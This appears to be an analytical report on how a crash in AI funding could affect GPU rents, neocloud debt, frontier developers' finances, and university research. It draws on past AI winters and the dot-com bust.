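Some analysts think tight credit caused part of the rise in rents. A neocloud that cannot borrow does not buy new chips, so customers who would have used them have to rent old ones. A funding crash could therefore push rents up at first, if builders lose funding before their customers do. Rents would fall when developers ran short of money and gave up rented chips, or when chips ordered before the crash came into use. Rents may already have begun to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental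 Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November, though it covers only a few weeks.

Even a large fall in rents would not necessarily make owners switch chips off. Each of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs about 2.1 kilowatts, based on SemiAnalysis' figures of 50 megawatts for about 24,000 chips. If electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one chip for an hour uses about 15 cents of power, while renting it out on a six-year contract brings in about $4 an hour. Staff, repairs and the building add to the running costs. But an owner who bought the chips cheaply could keep them running at a small fraction of today's rent, much as the railways kept running after their shareholders had lost their money.

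Old chips become worthless when newer ones do the same work for less than the old ones cost to run. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models delay this by giving older chips cheap, useful work. It finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn makes money from trade in computing, so it benefits if people believe chips hold their value, but the recent rise in H100 rents supports its argument. A severe crash would also slow the arrival of newer chips, which would help old ones stay useful for longer.

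### How a neocloud would default

Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the value of the chips, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. The customer contract behind the loan typically runs for five years and requires payment whether or not the customer uses the chips. Lenders also want the project to generate at least 1.3 times the cash it needs for interest and repayments. At that minimum, the cash can fall by 23% and still cover the payments. A smaller fall in the customer's rent could use up this margin, because running costs stay the same. If those costs take up a quarter of the rent, a fall of about 17% would do so.

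The chips are supposed to protect the lender if the borrower runs short of cash. In Feeley's example, a neocloud borrows $700 million to buy $1 billion of chips, and their resale value falls 57% in two years, in line with the earlier fall in H100 rents. The chips would then be worth $430 million, while the loan would be $700 million before any repayments.

Repayments would greatly reduce the lender's shortfall. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's recent loans run for about four and a half years once repayment begins, and repayment of its August loan starts about six months after the deal. With equal instalments on those terms, the neocloud would still owe about $467 million after two years, leaving the lender short by $37 million, compared with $270 million before repayments. But a hurried sale could easily widen the gap, and so could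 a default in the first few months, when the neocloud has repaid almost nothing.

This matters only if the customer cannot pay, or if the contract ends and the neocloud has to rent the chips out again for less. The neocloud would first use its own cash and ask its lenders for more time. They might well agree, because selling the chips in a falling market would make their loss certain.

If the neocloud still could not pay, the lenders could take possession. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan that Elon Musk's AI company xAI took out in 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders may take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. Lenders who do not want to run a rental business would look for a buyer with cash.

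The buyer of a failed neocloud's machines would pay less than the original owner did and could charge lower rents. Other neoclouds would then have to match those rents while still repaying loans based on the old prices, so one failure could lead to others. Customers might notice little beyond a new contract. An expert interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects the machines to survive a failure, though probably under new control and at new prices.

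Nvidia has given some neoclouds guarantees, typically lasting six years, that it will rent their chips at agreed prices if nobody else will. In Nishball and colleagues' example, a neocloud that relied entirely on the guarantee would make little or no profit but could still repay its lenders. The Information reports that Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds. The guarantees would protect many lenders in a moderate crash. In a severe one, Nvidia would have to pay rent on the chips while its own sales were falling, and it would have a great deal of computing to use or rent out.

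### CoreWeave's debt and its risk of default

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June 2026, Osmonbekov reports. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, but its net interest expense was $846 million and it lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave expected full-year revenue of about $13 billion and planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion, so it needed a lot of outside money.

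Some of that money now comes from customers, who paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter. This was more than its operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In November, the company ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

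Investors can insure a company's debt with credit default swaps, which pay out if it defaults. In mid-October, the yearly price of this insurance for CoreWeave peaked at just over 11.4% of the amount insured, according to Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*. Traders convert such a price into a probability by assuming how much lenders would get back. The usual assumption is 40%, so the insurer loses 60 cents on each dollar after a default. The probability of default within five years is then roughly

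1 − e^(−5 × 0.114 / 0.6) ≈ 61%

This agrees with Osmonbekov's figure of more than 60% for October. The price of the credit default swaps reached a new record of 13.14% on 25 November, implying a 68% risk of default, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026).

These percentages probably overstate the real risk, because buyers of insurance usually pay more than their expected loss. The percentages also depend on how much lenders are assumed to recover after a default. If lenders got back only 20%, the October price would imply a 51% chance of default. Still, the price shows that investors were seriously worried.

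CoreWeave's management replied that its backlog of signed orders, then worth $104 billion, could cover its debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of this depends on the company having enough capacity and delivering the services. The backlog had grown to $132.5 billion by the third-quarter results, but CoreWeave must build and pay for much of the capacity before it can collect the revenue.

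If CoreWeave defaulted, some of its lenders would be hurt more than others. One loan relies on Meta's contract and the equipment that serves it, and gives the lenders little claim on CoreWeave itself. If Meta kept paying, those lenders would have good reason to keep the chips running, perhaps under another operator. Lenders without such a contract would depend more on CoreWeave and on the resale value of its equipment. Many smaller neoclouds are probably in a worse position, since Gartner expects 80% of all neoclouds to stop operating by 2030.

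### Who could buy and run the hardware

Feeley expects the buyers to be hyperscalers, other companies with strong credit, and state-backed funds, and the sale of Global Crossing fits that pattern. Large clusters would be expensive even in a fire sale. McNulty describes $20 billion of financing for Colossus 2, a larger cluster built for xAI. Global Crossing sold for 4% of its cost, and a buyer paying 4% of that $20 billion would still need $800 million. Running costs would also exclude most universities and volunteer groups. A cluster that draws 50 megawatts all year uses about $31 million of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

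The buyer also needs people who know how to run it. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. McNulty calculates that about 9% of chips fail each year, based on the chip and memory faults among those interruptions. That would mean roughly 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. Many of these chips may work again after a restart or repair, so the permanent losses should be lower. But one faulty chip can stop a job running on thousands of others, or produce wrong results without warning and ruin the model.

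Data centre staff learn which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, but they often don't write this down. If they leave during a bankruptcy, the buyer gets a less productive cluster than the previous owner had. Lenders would therefore benefit from continuing to pay the staff while they look for a buyer.

A buyer could also break up a cluster and sell the servers, which often hold eight chips each. A university could house a few of them without a new grid connection. The servers could run models, adapt existing ones and train small ones, but without the original cluster's fast network they could not efficiently train a very large model together. Selling them to many buyers would also make it harder for governments to track who owns them.

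### What $1 million would rent

Renting avoids most of these problems, because the provider supplies the power, building and repairs. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 hours of H100 time. That would let a university or volunteer group run 41 chips continuously for a year, or about 500 for a month. If the price halved to $1.37, the same money would pay for 83 chips for a year or about 1,000 for a month.

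| Chip | Price per hour in autumn 2026 | Chips for a year with $1 million | If the price halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | 41 | 83 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 25 | 50 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 16 | 33 |

The H100 price is from mid-October and the other two are from early September, so the table does not fairly compare the chips' value. The table also leaves no money for staff, data or storage.

A $1 million budget is far too small to train a model as large as Llama 3. The 54 days of training that Meta documented used about 21 million chip-hours, which would cost $58 million at $2.74 an hour. The budget would cover 1.7% of that, or 3.4% if prices halved.

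Linked chips might also be hard to find, even with the budget to rent them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in one place in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Providers could also insist on long contracts and large advance payments, and some large neoclouds no longer rented out single servers. In such a market, a group that wants 500 linked chips for one month is an unattractive customer and would probably pay more per hour than the index price. After a crash, owners with idle clusters would have reason to accept short contracts and smaller customers, which could help a university as much as the lower price.

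## Which companies and governments would keep training the largest models

Companies with enough income from other businesses to pay for it are the most likely to keep training the largest models after a crash. Google is the safest of the leading developers by this measure, and OpenAI is the most exposed. The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 is a partial guide to what might happen to the weaker developers, but it is better evidence of which companies stay in business than of which can keep paying for expensive research.

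### What the dot-com crash did to companies

The Nasdaq share index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) followed 788 internet companies that had asked one American venture capital fund for money, and found that close to half survived for at least five years, though many people remember nearly every internet company failing. About two thirds of new manufacturers survive that long, but the dot-coms did at least as well as companies in other young industries.

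The sample includes only companies that had built a website and had something to sell. Another 205 internet ventures never got that far, and counting them as failures would lower the survival rate to about 40%. Similarly, 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active two years after the Nasdaq's low point, according to an article reposted by CIO Index.

Companies with venture capital were no more likely to survive than companies without it. Goldfarb and colleagues blame "Get Big Fast", a strategy of spending large amounts of capital to win customers before rivals can. The strategy was a mistake for most internet businesses.

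Funding fell much further than the number of internet companies did. New commitments to internet venture funds dropped from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues explain with a model why investors stopped almost completely instead of becoming more selective. In the model, venture capitalists learn early that large bets are failing and switch to smaller ones. The people who supply their money can see only that internet companies are failing, so they withdraw from careful and reckless projects alike.

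A well-run AI developer could lose its funding in the same way, but investors now seem to distinguish between companies. On 4 December 2026, after reports that OpenAI's sales had stalled, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% while Anthropic's hardly moved (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That is only one day of trading, and investors might be less discerning in a panic.

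Dot-coms commonly survived the crash, but few became great successes. Wang, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 substantial dot-coms were founded in the late 1990s. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study of more than 435 venture-funded dot-coms. A dollar invested in them had become $1.80 by the end of 2001, but almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies funded between 1995 and 1997. Amazon, the best-known survivor, sold €690 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. That money helped it keep operating while its shares lost more than 90% of their value.

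Dot-coms are an imperfect comparison for AI developers because their costs differ. A dot-com could cut its staff to a handful and keep its website running. An AI developer could also shrink, by selling models it had already trained or adapting somebody else's, but it would no longer be a frontier developer. Half of today's developers might survive a crash as companies, with only a few still training frontier models.

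### What downturns do to research and staff

*How Resilient Is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner, Nanda and Townsend, 2020) examined four decades of US patents. Patents from companies with venture capital were more influential than those from other companies, but the inventive output of venture-backed companies fell more in recessions. An AI start-up with an unusual research idea is therefore likely to fail early in a crash, even if the large developers carry on.

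Skilled staff also move towards safer employers. In *Flight to Safety*, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu studied a recruitment site for start-ups during the 2020 downturn. Job seekers shifted from young companies to established ones, and the young companies received fewer and weaker applications.

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects the leading AI developers to keep most of their staff because many researchers care more about the work than the pay. This is plausible for a developer whose share price has fallen but whose chips are still running. It is less plausible for one that has had to give up much of its computing power, because researchers who care mainly about the work would have good reason to move somewhere they can run experiments. Google could therefore gain staff from a crash without acquiring another company.

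### Which developers could pay for their own training

| Developer | Main income apart from investors' money | Could this income pay for frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising and cloud services | Yes |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Yes, if it chose to |
| Amazon | Shopping and cloud services | Yes, if it chose to |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes, if it built fewer data centres |
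| SpaceX | Starlink satellite internet and rocket launches | Probably only in part |
| Anthropic | AI sales | Nearly, while customers keep paying |
| OpenAI | AI sales and some advertising | No |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. Google also designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and can put its models into search and phones. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that this leaves Google and Anthropic as the only serious contenders. A crash could still hurt Google, because some of its cloud income comes from AI developers. Anthropic alone has promised to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would lose a very large customer but have more chips for its own models.

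Microsoft and Amazon also have the money, but Pejic notes that they rely heavily on models from other developers. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, only in December 2026. After a crash, buying a struggling developer might be cheaper for either company than building up its own research.

Meta's free cash flow is negative because it is investing heavily in data centres. If it built fewer of them, it could pay for training large models from its advertising income. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors cannot force him to stop.

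SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is a less clear case. Osmonbekov reports that Elon Musk says it would avoid the neoclouds' troubles because it has already borrowed $40 billion and earns money from Starlink. It also raised $85.7 billion by selling shares in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). This money would pay for a lot of training, but nearly all of it came from investors and lenders. Once it was spent, SpaceX would have to rely on income from Starlink and its rockets, which have large costs of their own.

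#### Anthropic

News reports give different totals for Anthropic's share sale in November because they leave out different parts of it. *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) covers only the first 980 million shares, sold at $83 each. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to selected investors. Anthropic (2026) announced the full total of $119.5 billion when the sale closed. The widely quoted $107 billion appears to include the private placement but not the banks' extra shares. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders, so Anthropic received roughly $117.6 billion before fees.

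All seven buyers in the private placement, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, supply chips or computing. More than a fifth of the total therefore came from companies that benefit when Anthropic spends more.

Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly all of its operating costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September and an operating loss of $567 million. That loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after spending $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

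If a crash removed a third of this revenue and Anthropic did not cut its costs, its operating loss would be about $25 billion a year. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale raised this to about $264 billion, before fees and later spending. That would cover such losses for about ten years.

This calculation is too optimistic because it leaves out most of what Anthropic has agreed to buy. Its commitments total $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, which current sales could support but much lower sales might not. Some contracts, such as the one with Nscale, let Anthropic withdraw, but doing so would leave the suppliers in financial trouble instead.

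Some of Anthropic's customers are themselves start-ups that spend investors' money. If they failed, the loss of revenue could exceed a third. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each paid more than $10 million over the previous year, but that figure does not show how many depend on venture capital.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). By December several outlets were reporting that growth had stopped. Both accounts are right, because sales rose during the third quarter and then levelled off. Annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, when it was some 20% below OpenAI's own forecast. That pace brings in $12.5 billion a quarter,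 so fourth-quarter revenue could easily be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue even if sales have not grown since September.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This accounting difference narrows the gap in revenue but explains little of the gap in losses.

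OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Even on the lower figure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. A company with such losses cannot pay for training from its sales.

OpenAI has also found investors harder to persuade. In March it obtained commitments of $122 billion. By October it had cut the target for its next round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company had raised $15 billion of this by 12 November. It was still struggling to complete the round in December.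 Pejic thinks OpenAI would raise less money and look weaker if it went public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion, but that investors have little reason to pay more when they can buy Anthropic's shares instead.

OpenAI held more than $130 billion at the end of September and expects to use up $45 billion of it in 2026. At that pace, its money would last almost three years, longer than the dot-com crash took to reach its lowest point.

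The greater danger to OpenAI is its contracts. It has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year. Even if OpenAI doubled its annual revenue to $100 billion and spent all of it on computing, its savings would cover the difference for only about a year and a half. It would have to renegotiate, and its suppliers might agree, since many of them have no other customer of that size. OpenAI could then continue for years as a smaller developer, with less computing than it has agreed to buy.

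### Chinese developers

Several of China's main developers belong to companies with other income. Alibaba earns money from shopping, Tencent from games and ByteDance from advertising. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Because they have other income, these companies resemble Google or Meta more than OpenAI, though they have much less to spend.

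Smaller Chinese developers are more exposed to a crash. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 while still losing money, and an American crash would probably make it harder for them to sell more. US rules already limit American investment in Chinese AI companies, so if American investors pulled out, they would do less direct damage than they would have a few years earlier.

Chip supply limits Chinese developers more than money does. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese factories struggle to make enough good replacements. The Chinese state has responded with money, including a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan set up in 2024. A Western crash would not remove the reasons for this support and might strengthen them, because officials could see a chance to catch up. It would relieve the chip shortage only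 if failed neoclouds outside China rented their machines to Chinese customers and American rules allowed it.

Chinese developers would probably keep training through a crash in the West, and the gap with the leading American developers would narrow if the Americans stopped buying more computing power. But Chinese developers would also have fewer new American methods and models to learn from. China could have its own crash too, because its local governments are already heavily in debt and fierce competition is holding down the price of AI. State support makes a complete halt unlikely, but some developers might not survive.

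### Governments as buyers, rescuers and owners

The US government has so far refused to promise a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for data centres cheaper. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout and that other developers would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

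Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but it is much weaker if a crash hits several at once. The US government has also shown that it will buy into a company it considers strategic. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised.

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School wants Congress to let federally funded research centres buy the data centres of bankrupt companies and offer computing to the public, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. The government would also pay for AI research that companies abandoned. Shareholders would still take their losses, which makes the plan easier to defend than a bailout. But training a frontier model also takes people who know how to do it, and most of them would still work for the surviving companies or be looking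 for jobs there.

Ramzanali also wants a law that would separate AI software companies from the owners of chips and data centres, much as the United States once separated commercial from investment banks. The Regulatory Review says this could make a crash less likely. The law would also break up Google's combination of chips, cloud and models, one of the main reasons to expect Google to keep training through a crash. Congress might have to choose between reducing the risk of a crash and preserving a company likely to keep training through one.

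Europe has fewer frontier developers to rescue. The European Union is supporting large public-private computing centres, which would give European developers somewhere to train models. But EU rules discourage governments from repeatedly rescuing the same company. Rescue aid normally lasts up to six months, and a company usually cannot receive it again for ten years. Governments can ask for exceptions, but these rules would not suit a developer that needed new money every year.

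Gulf states could act faster. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. Either might buy more if prices fell, much as a Singaporean state-linked company bought Global Crossing. But the US government can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, and it controls exports of the chips that Gulf data centres need. A Gulf fund could probably buy a minority stake in an American developer, but not a controlling one.

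These states have also made risky investments. Leicht points out that investors are funding plans for a few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, to run AI for the whole world, as well as plans for many countries to build their own computing capacity. The two kinds of plan can't both fully succeed, so a crash could shrink a Gulf fund's wealth just as an American developer asked it for help.

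Political support might disappear too. Leicht argues that AI companies depend on governments believing that AI matters enormously, and that a crash would weaken this belief even if the technology kept improving. Voters who dislike data centres would be unlikely to welcome a bailout for the companies that build them. Governments could more easily justify a rescue on military grounds, particularly if Chinese developers were catching up, but this justification would favour a developer willing to do military work.

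#### What safety conditions a rescue could carry

A government that funds an AI developer has the most bargaining power just before it pays. It could require the developer to accept outside testing before each release, report serious incidents, protect its models from theft and keep a minimum number of safety staff. If it paid in instalments, it could withhold the next one when the developer broke the terms. The government wouldn't need a new AI law to do this, because a lender can set any terms the borrower will accept.

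Governments do not always use this power. When the United States bought its share of Intel, the company announced that the government would have no seat on its board and no rights to extra information. A similar deal with an AI developer would make taxpayers part-owners without giving officials any extra information about its models.

Conditions on a loan end when the loan is repaid. After the United States rescued its banks in 2008, ten of them repaid $68 billion in June 2009, partly to escape limits on executives' pay. An AI developer that recovered quickly could likewise escape its safety conditions by repaying early, unless the government wrote them into a licence or the company's charter.

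A government that owns part of a developer makes money when the developer releases models sooner, but it may also have to decide whether those models are safe. Giving the stake to the finance ministry and the testing to an independent agency would help, though both would still answer to the same leaders. The conditions of a rescue would also bind only the company that needed it. If Google needed no help, it would accept no conditions, and the rescued developer would complain that it had to compete under stricter rules.

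### Who would probably remain

In a mild crash, all seven American developers and the large Chinese ones would probably keep training the largest models. Spending on computing would still be growing, and even OpenAI could live on its savings for a while. The main doubt is about OpenAI, which plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 but might have to cancel the sale if AI share prices fell steeply before then. Cancelling would make the crash moderate rather than mild for OpenAI.

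After a moderate crash, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could still fund their own training. Anthropic and SpaceX would probably stay at the frontier because they raised so much money beforehand, as Amazon did before the crash in 2000. OpenAI would probably give up some of its computing contracts and might fall behind. Smaller developers in the US and China would have to sell themselves, specialise or close. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would keep training large models in China.

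This forecast may be too optimistic about Anthropic. Its revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so nobody has seen how its customers behave in a downturn. Businesses that quickly increased their use of AI could reduce it just as quickly or switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

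In a severe crash, Google is the American company most likely to keep training the largest models, alongside one or two large Chinese companies with state support. Meta might continue if Zuckerberg insisted. Anthropic and OpenAI could last for some time on their savings, but if the crash lasted several years, either might need a rich owner. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the obvious candidates. Competition authorities would normally resist such a purchase, but US law can allow it when the company would otherwise fail and no available buyer would harm competition less.

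A severe crash would happen only if the hyperscalers cut back, which is a problem for this forecast. Google could stop training larger models and still have a very profitable search business, and its shareholders might approve. Anthropic has nothing else to sell, so it would have to keep improving its models for as long as it could afford to. Staying at the frontier would also cost less if the richest companies had stopped advancing it. A specialist with $200 billion in the bank could then keep training frontier models after a hyperscaler had chosen to stop.

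## What universities and public laboratories could carry on

Universities and public laboratories could keep AI research going through a long funding crash, but they could not train models as large as those of Google or Anthropic. The best evidence comes from the two "AI winters", earlier periods when funders lost interest in the field. Expensive projects suffered most in both, while many university staff carried on with work that needed little money.

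### The cuts of the 1970s

The military research agency now called DARPA provided most of the funding for American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Most of the early money went to a few laboratories and came with few conditions. For example, one computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with hardly any specific objectives.

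In the early 1970s Congress barred DARPA from paying for research that had no direct military use. In 1974 the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. Britain cut more deeply. After the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, the government ended support for AI at most British universities. Large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

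The field kept growing anyway. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh tracks the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. It grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 five years later, when one in eleven members of the society belonged to it. Haigh thinks the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates later shaped how the field remembered the period. Meanwhile, AI spread to many other universities.

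Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so these figures measure interest in AI better than they measure research. They are still evidence against a general collapse. The 1970s are also a fairly mild test, because companies had little money in AI to withdraw.

### The collapse after 1987

The second winter followed a commercial boom, which makes it a closer comparison. Companies were excited about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Public funding grew too, with DARPA's annual support for AI set to rise from $14 million to $44 million under a new programme, according to Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed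 to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

Ordinary workstations could soon run the same software as Lisp machines for less money, and the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. Expert systems also took skilled staff to maintain. The best-known success, at the computer maker DEC, worked out which parts each customer's order required, but by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987.

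None of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today. According to Senator, two lasted until other companies bought them in the late 1990s, and a third did not sell its assets until 2019.

Universities changed even more slowly. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established staff moved to other fields in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for doctoral students and young researchers. A university can therefore keep its professors through a bust and still train far fewer people to replace them. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

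*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008), as summarised in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), traced the second AI winter to three causes. Governments cut research funding in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran to completion. AI researchers disowned expert systems, which worked well in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. Hardware for AI also became cheap enough to disrupt the established order in research.

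The first of these causes does not fit the dates well, since ten years after the cuts DARPA was about to triple its AI budget. But the delay itself is plausible, and it would matter in a future crash, because a university group with a new five-year grant might hardly notice the first two years of the crash. Cheap hardware would hurt the neoclouds, as it hurt the makers of Lisp machines, but it would give universities more computing for the same grant.

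### How neural networks survived

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, and all of today's leading AI models are built from them. During the boom in expert systems, the main AI textbooks ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a couple of sentences, so many of the people who studied them worked in psychology, engineering or physics. Haigh names groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano that kept developing them while most computer scientists paid little attention.

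The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports researchers at many universities, helped Canada play its part in this. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly for a CIFAR fellowship and partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. In 2004 Hinton and others persuaded the institute to start a programme on neural networks, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared computing's highest award with Hinton. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

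Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in taking credit. But Hinton has also said that the move to Canada would never have happened without the institute.

Industrial laboratories also helped. In the mid-1980s, Bell Labs began work on neural networks that read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using the technology. Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, which did not need AI to make money. Google's advertising income could protect research in the same way after a crash.

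In 2012 Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. That result helped set off the present boom.

This history is encouraging but selective. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, while other ideas that attracted researchers in the same years, such as artificial life, achieved much less. Neural-network researchers also had little to lose in 1987, because they had benefited little from the boom. Today's universities are much more involved in the current one. Senator found that one paper at a large annual AI conference mentioned large language models in its title in 2022, and 264 did in 2025. Few people may now be working on another inexpensive, neglected idea that could outlast a crash.

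### What has changed since the winters

AI has become much more expensive. Corporate investment in 2024 was more than $252 billion, by a count that Senator cites, or about 85 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. If H100 chips ran at 40% of their top speed and rented for $2.74 an hour each, that much computing would cost nearly $1 billion. Newer chips would reduce the bill, but it would still be hundreds of millions of dollars, not counting staff and failed experiments.

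Public grants could also shrink in the same downturn. The economist Gita Gopinath has warned that record debt could limit the US government's ability to stimulate the economy after an AI crash, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Research would then compete with other public spending. But a recession can also bring universities more money. The 2009 US stimulus gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, an extra $3 billion.

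Governments can cut grants for political reasons even without a crash. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) reported that Ontario agreed in 2018 to give CIFAR $4 million a year for five years, then cancelled the deal after one payment. Neural networks had already made the institute famous by then. It survived because it also had money from the federal government, universities and private donors. A university group that depends on a single grant would have been in much more trouble.

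Expert systems lost their funding largely because they disappointed the people who bought them. If AI models were still improving during a new funding crash, governments would have little technical reason to stop supporting university research on them.

### What a small budget can invent

Researchers with little computing power may still be able to find better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. All concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted how fast the hardware was.

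About half of the inventions needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Estimates of GPT-2's training compute are a few times 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in a week or two. Renting them for two weeks at $2.74 an hour each would cost less than $8,000.

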